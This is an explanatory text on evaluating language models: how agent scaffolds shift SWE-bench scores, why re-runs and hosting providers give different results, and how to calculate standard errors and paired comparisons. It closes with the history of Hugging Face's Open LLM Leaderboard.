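In the tests described so far, a model gives one answer per question. Developers of new open models now put more weight on tests in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to finish a task. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kili Technology lists scores of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and 91.2 on BrowseComp (finding facts on the web).

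A model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program by itself. An agent scaffold runs the commands that the model writes and sends back the results. Papers on agents often call the scaffold a harness, but it does a different job from a program like lm-eval. Prompt wording and answer extraction can affect agent scores too, and the scaffold adds many more settings that can change them.

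### How an agent test runs

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a typical test, with 1,865 programming tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 software projects. Each task comes from a real change that fixed a bug or added a feature. The tester sets up the project as it was before the change, in an isolated environment called a container, and gives the agent a description of what the software should do. The original changes averaged 107 lines across four files.

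The scaffold sends the model this description and a list of tools. The model might reply with a command that searches the code for a function. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. The model may then open a file, edit it and run some tests. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

A separate program then applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project. The task counts as solved only if the new tests, which failed on the old code, now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

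### What the scaffold decides

A long run can produce more text than the model can take in, so the scaffold has to cut or summarize some of it. If it cuts a test report in the wrong place, the model may never see the error it needs to fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that removes the middle of long outputs, because the final results are usually at the end.

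Models also differ in which tools they use well. Gupta and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models prefer to edit files through a particular patch format, while Grok 4.20 did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing and better with separate ones. A model that can fix a bug will still fail if the scaffold can't read its commands. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how often models wrote tool commands in the format each scaffold requires. Across five scaffolds, GLM-4.7 ranged from 100% to 0%, and GPT-5.2 from 84% to 14%.

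When a command fails, one scaffold may show the model the error, another may retry and a third may end the run. Some scaffolds make the model check its work before submitting. Scaffolds and testers also set limits on turns, time, tokens and memory. Scale allowed most models 250 turns and some only 50, but ranks them all together. When Gupta and colleagues removed the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2, scores rose by roughly 5 to 10 points.

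An agent's score also depends on what outside information it can access. The public SWE-bench Pro containers included each project's later history, so an agent could look up the correct fix. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this inflated some models' scores by up to 6.9%. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history and blocking access to the code-hosting site GitHub.

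### Tracing two well-known figures

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this widely cited comparison as evidence that scaffolds matter more than models.

The lower figure, 45.89% with a margin of error of 3.6 points, comes from Scale's ranking, which used a scaffold called SWE-Agent. The higher figure is harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues cite a page by Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, but that page no longer lists the figure. A chart by Quesma (2026) includes it among self-reported scores. Augment Code, which sells a competing scaffold called Auggie, ran its own test of Claude Code and got a much lower result.

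| Tester | Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | SWE-Agent | 45.9% |
| Qwen team | SWE-Agent | 51.6% |
| Qwen team | mini-SWE-agent | 50.2% |
| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 51.4% |
| Augment Code | Claude Code | 49.8% |
| Augment Code | Cursor | 50.2% |
| Augment Code | Auggie | 51.8% |
| Self-reported, in Quesma's chart | Claude Code | 55.4% |

Two teams using SWE-Agent got results 5.7 points apart, and the two Claude Code scores differ by almost as much. Apart from Scale's, all the runs with a named tester fall within about 2 points of each other. The 9.5-point gap is therefore poor evidence for the scaffold's effect, because much of it seems to come from other differences between the runs.

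The other figure is for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. The research group Epoch AI reported that changing the scaffold moved this model's score by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks, and GPT-5's by up to 11%. Zhang and colleagues treat these as percentage points. Epoch's article gives only the largest differences and does not name the scaffolds that produced them, so a reader can't tell whether one of them was a bad fit for the model.

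### The same models under several scaffolds

The Qwen team's report gives fuller results for open-weight models. The team ran all the models itself, with a limit of 300 turns:

| Model | Verified, SWE-Agent | Verified, mini-SWE-agent | Verified, OpenHands | Pro, SWE-Agent | Pro, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 67.2% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 39.4% |
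| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 40.8% | 39.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | – | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks last under two scaffolds and first under a third, although only 2 points separate the models under the third. On SWE-bench Pro, its score drops 13.6 points when the scaffold changes from SWE-Agent to mini-SWE-agent, which works through the command line. MiniMax-M2.1's score drops 1.7 points with the same change.

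CAIS found a similar pattern with closed models. GPT-5.4-nano scored 52.1% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding product, but 37.4% with Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. A shared scaffold, like a shared prompt, can favour some models over others.

Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest scaffold had no retries or checks and kept the whole conversation. The second shortened the conversation, simplified the tools and retried failed commands. The third also checked each step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

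| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal coding scores and built very different scaffolds, so a high ratio was likely from the start. They also count six reversals in the order of two models, three of which depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

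Experiments from late 2026 mostly found smaller effects on scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and a third model, Inkling, under several scaffolds on a revised set of 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent.

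The Belgian research centre imec also found that cost varied more than success. In its *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33 of 64 tasks with Codex, at a computing cost of $22.80, and 32 with Claude Code, at $45. Qwen3.8-27B solved 28 to 33 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

Some of the remaining variation is chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that switching scaffolds on a set of hard problems changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and that repeating a run with the same scaffold changed the same share. The paper also cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the lower score mostly reflects the connection rather than the model or the scaffold.

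Gupta and colleagues tested 38 models with a single scaffold, adapting only a few details to each model family. They matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases, including for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, likewise found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own general scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Scaffolds seem to have large effects on scores mainly when they lack something the model needs, such as a familiar editing tool or enough turns. These effects may also be shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench Verified scores that range across scaffolds from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

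### Two proposals for comparing agent scores

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody should compare models by their agent scores unless the testers disclose the scaffold. The scaffold determines what information the model receives and how a run recovers from errors. They accept comparisons that use one scaffold for all models or test every model with every scaffold.

They also claim that, on long tasks and among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model. They say a grid experiment with the opposite result would refute this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is strong evidence against the claim if its three models are close enough in ability. The case for disclosure does not depend on this claim, because a scaffold that makes little difference on average can still lower one model's score by 13.6 points.

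Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that testers must first decide what they are judging. To compare models, they should keep the scaffold, limits and environment the same. To compare complete systems, they should let each developer choose its own scaffold and set common rules for tasks, marking and resources. Zhu and colleagues compare this to motor racing, where an engine test measures the engine but a lap time also depends on the car, tyres and driver. Testers can also vary the conditions to see whether a result still holds.

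One objection to a fixed scaffold is that developers get no credit for building a better one. Zhu and colleagues would therefore keep separate rankings for models and systems. They also advise against using a commercial product as the common scaffold, because its makers may have designed it around one model.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 are a good test of both proposals. Suppose their model cards report SWE-bench Pro scores of 46.0% for DeepSeek and 39.1% for MiniMax without naming a scaffold. DeepSeek would appear to lead by 6.9 points. If the cards instead reported 32.4% for DeepSeek and 40.8% for MiniMax, DeepSeek would appear to trail by 8.4 points. Disclosing the scaffolds would let readers see that each comparison tests the two models with different scaffolds.

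Naming the scaffold is not enough to make scores comparable, however. In Scale's ranking, which also uses SWE-Agent, MiniMax scores 36.8% and DeepSeek 15.6%, about a third of what the Qwen team measured for DeepSeek. A lower turn limit may partly explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure form that would reveal such a difference, since it also covers limits.

Even with full disclosure, the reader must decide which result to use, and Zhu and colleagues' distinction helps. When the models are compared in a shared scaffold, DeepSeek leads by 5.2 points with SWE-Agent and MiniMax leads by 6.7 with mini-SWE-agent, so neither is better in general. A company free to choose between these scaffolds would get the highest score from DeepSeek with SWE-Agent, but one that expects to change scaffolds might prefer MiniMax, whose score barely changes. The reader can make these comparisons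 only because the Qwen team named its scaffolds and ran both models with each, so the second proposal depends on the first.

### What a card should state for an agent score

An agent score needs the same basic details as a score on a question set, such as the model's exact version, its reasoning setting, the program or service that ran it and the number of attempts per task. The lists in both papers and the problems above suggest that a card should also give:

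- the benchmark's version and the number of tasks, since SWE-bench Pro's public set has 731 tasks in the first version and 642 in the second;
- the scaffold's name, version and settings, with any changes made for this model;
- the tools, and whether the agent could use the internet or see the project's later history;
- how much of the conversation the scaffold kept, and how it shortened the rest;
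- the limits on turns, time, tokens, cost and memory;
- the rules for retrying, checking and stopping;
- the number of complete runs, and whether crashes and timeouts counted as failures;
- the tokens or money spent per solved task;
- whether the score is meant to describe the model or a complete system.

The service that runs the model can also change the score, which is easy to overlook. Epoch reports that the company MiniMax found a 23-point difference on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one. As with question sets, saved logs help others check a score, because they record whether an agent ran out of time or found the answer online.

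### Whether agent tests have an equivalent of lm-eval

Shared software now handles part of an agent test. Harbor, which CAIS used for its runs, starts the containers, runs an agent in them and marks the result. The second version of SWE-bench Pro supplies each task as a Harbor folder with its own marking program and a reference solution. According to Morph, the benchmark's rules also keep the agent offline and require marking in a fresh environment. This does for tasks and marking roughly what lm-eval's task files do for question sets.

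Harbor lets the tester choose the scaffold, and no default is universal. Mini-SWE-agent comes closest to being one. Epoch considers it usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring how much a model can achieve. Scale's ranking includes runs with both SWE-Agent and mini-SWE-agent, and many developers report scores from their own scaffolds. Developers who sell their scaffolds also have a commercial reason to keep them different.

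The tests also change quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro because training data increasingly contained material from the older test. By July, according to Fullscript, OpenAI had found that 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and had withdrawn the recommendation. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch made major changes to its scaffold for that test in February, so a model's scores from before and after the changes may differ for this reason alone.

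Some rankings now list each combination of model and scaffold separately. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists Kimi K2.5 three times, once each with Kimi CLI, OpenCode and Claude Code, and gives the version of each. Readers can then compare models within one scaffold or look for the best combination, without confusing the two.

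## Re-running published scores, and how much of a difference is chance

The most direct way to check a published score is to run the test again. If outsiders get the same score, it does not depend on something only the developer had, such as an undisclosed prompt. But a matching score is no evidence that the test measures what its makers claim. If the answer key contained mistakes, everyone who ran the test would get the same wrong scores.

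Two runs rarely agree to the last decimal place, so a reader also needs to know how large a gap chance alone can produce.

### Stanford's re-run of MMLU

In 2024, Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, re-ran MMLU on 25 models and compared the results with the scores the developers had reported. They used every test question in all 57 subjects and showed each model the same five solved examples per subject. Each model had to write the letter of its answer because many companies' services don't return probabilities.

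| Model | Developer's score | HELM's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 (closed) | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Claude Instant (closed) | 73.4 | 68.8 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 (closed) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus (closed) | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (closed) | 71.8 | 70.0 | −1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
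| Qwen1.5 32B | 73.4 | 74.4 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

Of the 17 open-weight models in the full list, all but Mistral 7B scored within 2 points of the developer's figure, and 13 scored above it. All eight closed models scored lower, six of them by more than 2 points. Claude Instant and Qwen1.5 32B have the same published score but finished 5.6 points apart in the re-run.

Mai and Liang could not test the closed models in quite the same way as the developers had, so their results don't prove that the developers inflated their scores. Anthropic's service rejected any prompt for Claude 2 that was not formatted as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, so Mai and Liang had to rewrite the prompts. Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences, which HELM would have marked wrong, until they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. OpenAI and Google had run the published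 tests of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 on internal versions that outsiders can't use, a problem that doesn't arise with open weights.

Re-runs can also disagree with each other. An earlier outside team measured 65.2% for Google's Gemini Pro with five examples in the prompt, almost 5 points below HELM's result and 6.6 below Google's. One failed attempt to reproduce a published score is therefore weak evidence against the developer's figure.

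Some published scores come from a procedure that few others would think to use. Google reported 90.0% for its larger model, Gemini Ultra, using an elaborate method with step-by-step reasoning, and compared this with GPT-4's ordinary 5-shot score. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary 5-shot method.

### Comparing a re-run question by question

Two runs can have the same overall score even if the model got different questions right. Batzner and colleagues therefore compared results question by question. They re-ran three open-weight models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and looked up the same questions in HELM's public records. They matched questions by the text of the prompt and the correct answer, because the same question number could refer to a different question in another run.

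The questions matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, a test about pairs of product listings. Both runs had 1,000 questions, numbered identically, but not one question was the same. HELM picks these questions from a larger table using a fixed random seed. A newer version of the data library pandas had put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different rows. Someone who compared only the two percentages would have had no reason to suspect this.

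The largest disagreement on matching questions was on a test of reasoning from written rules. Pythia's answers in HELM's records were all empty and scored zero, but in the re-run Pythia wrote answers and got a few points. HELM had run Pythia through the hosting company Together AI, where every answer began with a line break. HELM was set to stop at the first line break, so it discarded everything the model wrote.

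On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed for about 92% of questions with all three models. HELM draws answers at random on this test, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because they are either both right or both wrong. With p = 0.04 for every question, this comes to 92%. Agreement of 92% may therefore sound impressive when it mostly consists of the model being wrong twice.

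A few smaller differences remained, mainly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspected the software that ran the model, but HELM's records lacked the details they needed to tell whether the cause was its numerical precision, its tokenizer or something else.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

A model may write different text each time it is given the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This is because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the result.

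*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 changes the result. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1. At 32-bit precision, both orders give the same answer.

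A graphics chip splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel. The type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size all affect how the sums are split and added. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the runs pick different words, the rest of the text can diverge.

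Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which varied the type of chip, the number of chips (two or four) and the batch size. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups in bfloat16 and zero at 32 bits. It is a reasoning model, so its long answers have many chances to diverge. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes short answers, the standard deviation was 1.71 points.

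These figures look alarming partly because the AIME set has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Rounding can make a comparison on a very small test unreliable, but it can't explain a 5-point gap on a test as large as MMLU.

Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit precision for anyone who reports a single greedy run. To save memory, their software stores the weights in 16 bits and does only the calculations in 32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction with less overhead, which adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches but does not guarantee identical text. The paper also cautions that repeating an answer reliably does not make it correct.

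### The same open model from different hosts

Many testers pay a hosting provider to run large open-weight models, and the provider chooses the hardware, the software and often the precision. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and found that the provider was the largest source of variation in scores. GLM-4.6 scored from about 80% at the best hosts to below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's description of the chart.

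Those two hosts were among several that returned empty or cut-off answers. Others refused requests when too many arrived, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch tried each question up to three times and then counted a failed request as a wrong answer, which it does not do for its regular rankings. The lowest scores therefore reflect unreliable service more than damage to the model. Hosts also had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models.

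Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and providers, measures how much the host affects a model's accuracy. It runs the official weights itself and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of its own result. In August 2026, some hosts of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of using software tools, compared with 37% for the company's own copy. For GLM-5.2, the strictest limits on answer length cut the score on a set of hard questions by at least half. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the company's own result within the margin of error.

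A host's results can also change over time. In an August 2025 chart that Willison reproduced, gpt-oss-120b had a median score of 93.3% over 32 runs of AIME 2025 at six hosts, including Together AI, but 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put Amazon at 104% of the reference and Azure at 97%, but Together AI at 81% and Google at 78%. The tests were different, so the figures don't measure how much each host changed, but a host's good result one year doesn't guarantee a good result the next.

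Quantization, which compresses a model by lowering its numerical precision, is often suspected when scores differ. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 13 services that offered gpt-oss-120b at 16-bit precision with six that used 8 bits. The 8-bit services scored 5.5 points lower on MATH500 and 9.0 lower on AIME 2025. This is weak evidence about precision, because the services may have differed in other ways. The paper also gives the widest AIME gap as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another. OpenAI released most of the model's weights in a 4-bit format, so it isn't clear what a 16-bit version would preserve.

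Comparing a host's text with that of a reference copy of the model can show that they differ, but not why. *DiFR* (2025) reports such a comparison for hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged from a 16-bit copy more than other hosts did. Heavy quantization could explain this, but so could a harmless difference in the chat template.

Developers of open models have a stake in these problems because users may blame the model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot traced many complaints about low benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking to users' sampling settings. Moonshot then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on its own service. Further tests showed widespread differences between that service and other hosts, so Moonshot released a set of checks that hosts can run in about 15 hours on two servers.

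The program that runs a model can cause errors even when the weights haven't changed. On Moonshot's service, an earlier Kimi K2 model made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no formatting errors. In vLLM 0.11.0, tool calls from the released weights were so unreliable that vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the set-up as broken.

### The standard error of a score

Even with perfect software, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the similar questions its makers could have written. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another.

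Suppose that a model would get a share p of all those questions right. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and the average score is p. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so the average of the squared scores is also p. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is its square root:

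SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. HumanEval has 164 Python programming problems. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 164) = 0.031, or 3.1 points, so the interval extends about 6 points on either side. The released MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, slightly fewer than the original paper reports, and the same score there has an interval of about 0.7 points on either side.

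| Test | Questions | 95% interval at 80% correct | 95% interval at 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | ±14.3 | ±17.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±6.1 | ±7.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ±5.6 | ±7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±3.5 | ±4.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | ±0.7 | ±0.8 |

The formula is only a rough guide for a test as small as AIME. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions, so benchmarks with a few hundred questions can't separate models 2 points apart.

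The formula also assumes the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several questions about it. Miller found that allowing for this grouping raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

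### Chance in the questions and chance in the runs

When a model draws its answers at random, the variance of its score is the sum of two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness in its answers.

A model that always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong has the same standard error on a single run as a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right. Repeating the test makes the estimate more precise for the second model but not for the first, whose score can change only with new questions.

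Real models fall in between. Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Differences between questions then contribute 1/12 to the variance, and randomness in the answers contributes 1/6. Averaging two runs cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for most models.

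Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove the randomness with less computing. On a true-or-false test, the model will then always give the answer it used to give more often, so it will always miss a question it used to get right 40% of the time. In his example, this triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single random run, so the score is no more precise than one from such a run, and further runs can't improve it.

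Some reports give only the spread between repeated runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows why that can mislead. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeated runs would show no variation, but on another 100 questions each total could easily change by 5, so there is no good reason to think the second model is better. The spread between runs is enough only when questions outside the test don't matter, as when someone is trying to reproduce a published score.

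### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take separate tests, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the variances of the two scores. A HumanEval score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 6. Wang calculates that the difference has to reach 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

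Two models being compared usually answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. If a test happens to have many easy questions, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly changes. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each question before averaging.

Suppose two models score 80% and 78% on the same 1,000 questions. If the scores are treated as separate tests, the 2-point lead has a 95% interval of ±3.6 points and could easily be chance. But if both models are right on 760 questions and both wrong on 180, the better model alone is right on 40 and the other alone on 20. The difference per question is then +1 on 40 questions, −1 on 20 and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596 and a standard error of 0.77 points. The interval shrinks to ±1.5 points, so the lead is probably real.

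Pairing helps less when the models have different strengths. If one model had correctly answered 120 questions that the other missed, and the other had correctly answered 100 that the first missed, the scores could still be 80% and 78%, but the interval would be ±2.9 points.

Wang measured how much pairing helps, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, pairing reduces the score gap needed for statistical significance from 11 points to 8, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs help so much because most of the uncertainty left after pairing usually comes from randomness in the models' answers.

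A paired comparison requires the results for each question, which model cards seldom include. In Wang's data, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score on many benchmarks. A reader with only two percentages can therefore use the intervals in the table above as a rough guide to the gap between two models, provided both were tested under the same conditions. At around 80% correct on GPQA Diamond, a lead of less than about 5.6 points could be due to chance.

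Small tests also limit what a re-run can reveal about developers. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
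| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. The agreement is reassuring, especially for the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose scores Epoch reproduced to within half a point. But a published score would have had to be off by 4 to 6 points to fail this check. The standard errors are about what the formula gives for 198 questions, so they include chance in the choice of questions, even though the developers and Epoch used the same ones. A paired check, which compares results question by question, would have been stricter because it removes that source of chance.

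Epoch has also found a gap too large to be due to chance. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a margin of error of 3 points. Epoch believes it and Anthropic used different settings, but it could not identify which ones because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

Scores for less prominent models may be less reliable. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested 500 popular models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and found that about 88% of the developers overstated performance in the model card. These are small classifiers, so the figure doesn't apply to general language models. Some of the gap between reported and measured scores may come from the choice of test data, since the researchers used three standard datasets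 and few developers disclosed their training data.

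## The Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 to 2025

Hugging Face started its own ranking of open models in 2023, after its reinforcement learning team tried to compare some results with published scores and found them nearly impossible to reproduce, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Developers had released scores without the code behind them, often after choosing the prompts that suited their model best. So the team ran a few models under identical conditions and put the results online.

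Other people soon wanted their models on the list. After about six weeks the company handed the project to Clémentine Fourrier and Nathan Habib, who turned it into a service that anyone could submit a model to. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a mid-2024 interview with Fourrier, reports that 7,400 models had been tested by then, most of them submitted by users. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* gives a final count of over 11,000.

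### One version of the code for every model

The leaderboard was a thin layer around lm-eval. It ran on spare capacity in Hugging Face's computing cluster, and the company stored the results in a public dataset. The maintainers pinned lm-eval to one exact version, so they ran the same test on a model submitted in December as on one submitted in July, even if EleutherAI had changed lm-eval in between.

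For the first edition, the team looked through the main papers of the time and chose the tests that appeared most often: ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. All four were multiple-choice tests. A dispute over the MMLU scores broke out within months. In November 2023, Fourrier, posting as clefourrier (2023), announced three more tests in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*: GSM8K, DROP and WinoGrande. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two words correctly fills a gap. The maintainers re-evaluated more than 2,000 models on the new tests. The ranking of base models hardly changed, but many fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters or more changed rank.

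DROP stayed on the leaderboard for only a few weeks. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on it, including some that did well on the other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* traces this to two scoring faults. The program didn't recognize a correct answer of "10" if the model followed it with a line break. It also ended each answer at the first full stop, so "12.25" became "12" and no model got any decimal answer right. The full stop rule hurt good models most, because they often invented the next passage after a correct answer, and the extra words lowered their scores.

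EleutherAI had not introduced these faults. Its version followed the benchmark's official code very strictly. Fixing them properly would have meant regenerating more than half of the answers, so Hugging Face removed the test.

### New tests in June 2024

By 2024 the best models were reaching the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some developers had also trained on instruction data that included material from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, so their scores on those two tests no longer measured general ability. Others had lost points unfairly, because the GSM8K test stopped an answer at the first colon. Hugging Face replaced the whole set:

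| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder MMLU-style questions with up to ten options | 10% (assumed) |
| GPQA | Answer science questions written by specialists, with four options | 25% |
| MuSR | Solve murder mysteries and similar puzzles of about 1,000 words | 20% to 50%, by puzzle type |
| BBH | Complete 23 varied reasoning tasks | Depends on the task |
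| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a set of competition mathematics | 0% |
| IFEval | Follow exact instructions, such as including a given keyword | 0% |

The maintainers worked with EleutherAI to write separate lm-eval task files for the leaderboard, so later changes to the ordinary files would not affect it. They also added chat templates, which the first edition lacked.

The last column matters because Hugging Face now rescaled every score before averaging. A score at the level of guessing became 0, a perfect score stayed at 100, and anything below guessing also counted as 0:

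rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (100 − guessing score)

Meta's Llama-2-7B answered 18.61% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. With ten options per question, random guessing would get about 10% right, so the rescaled score is 100 × (18.61 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 9.57, the figure on the leaderboard. For MuSR and BBH, where the number of options varies, the maintainers rescaled each part separately and averaged the results. In *Raw results to normalized results*, the user Ilyasch2 had tried several other methods without success before the maintainers explained this method.

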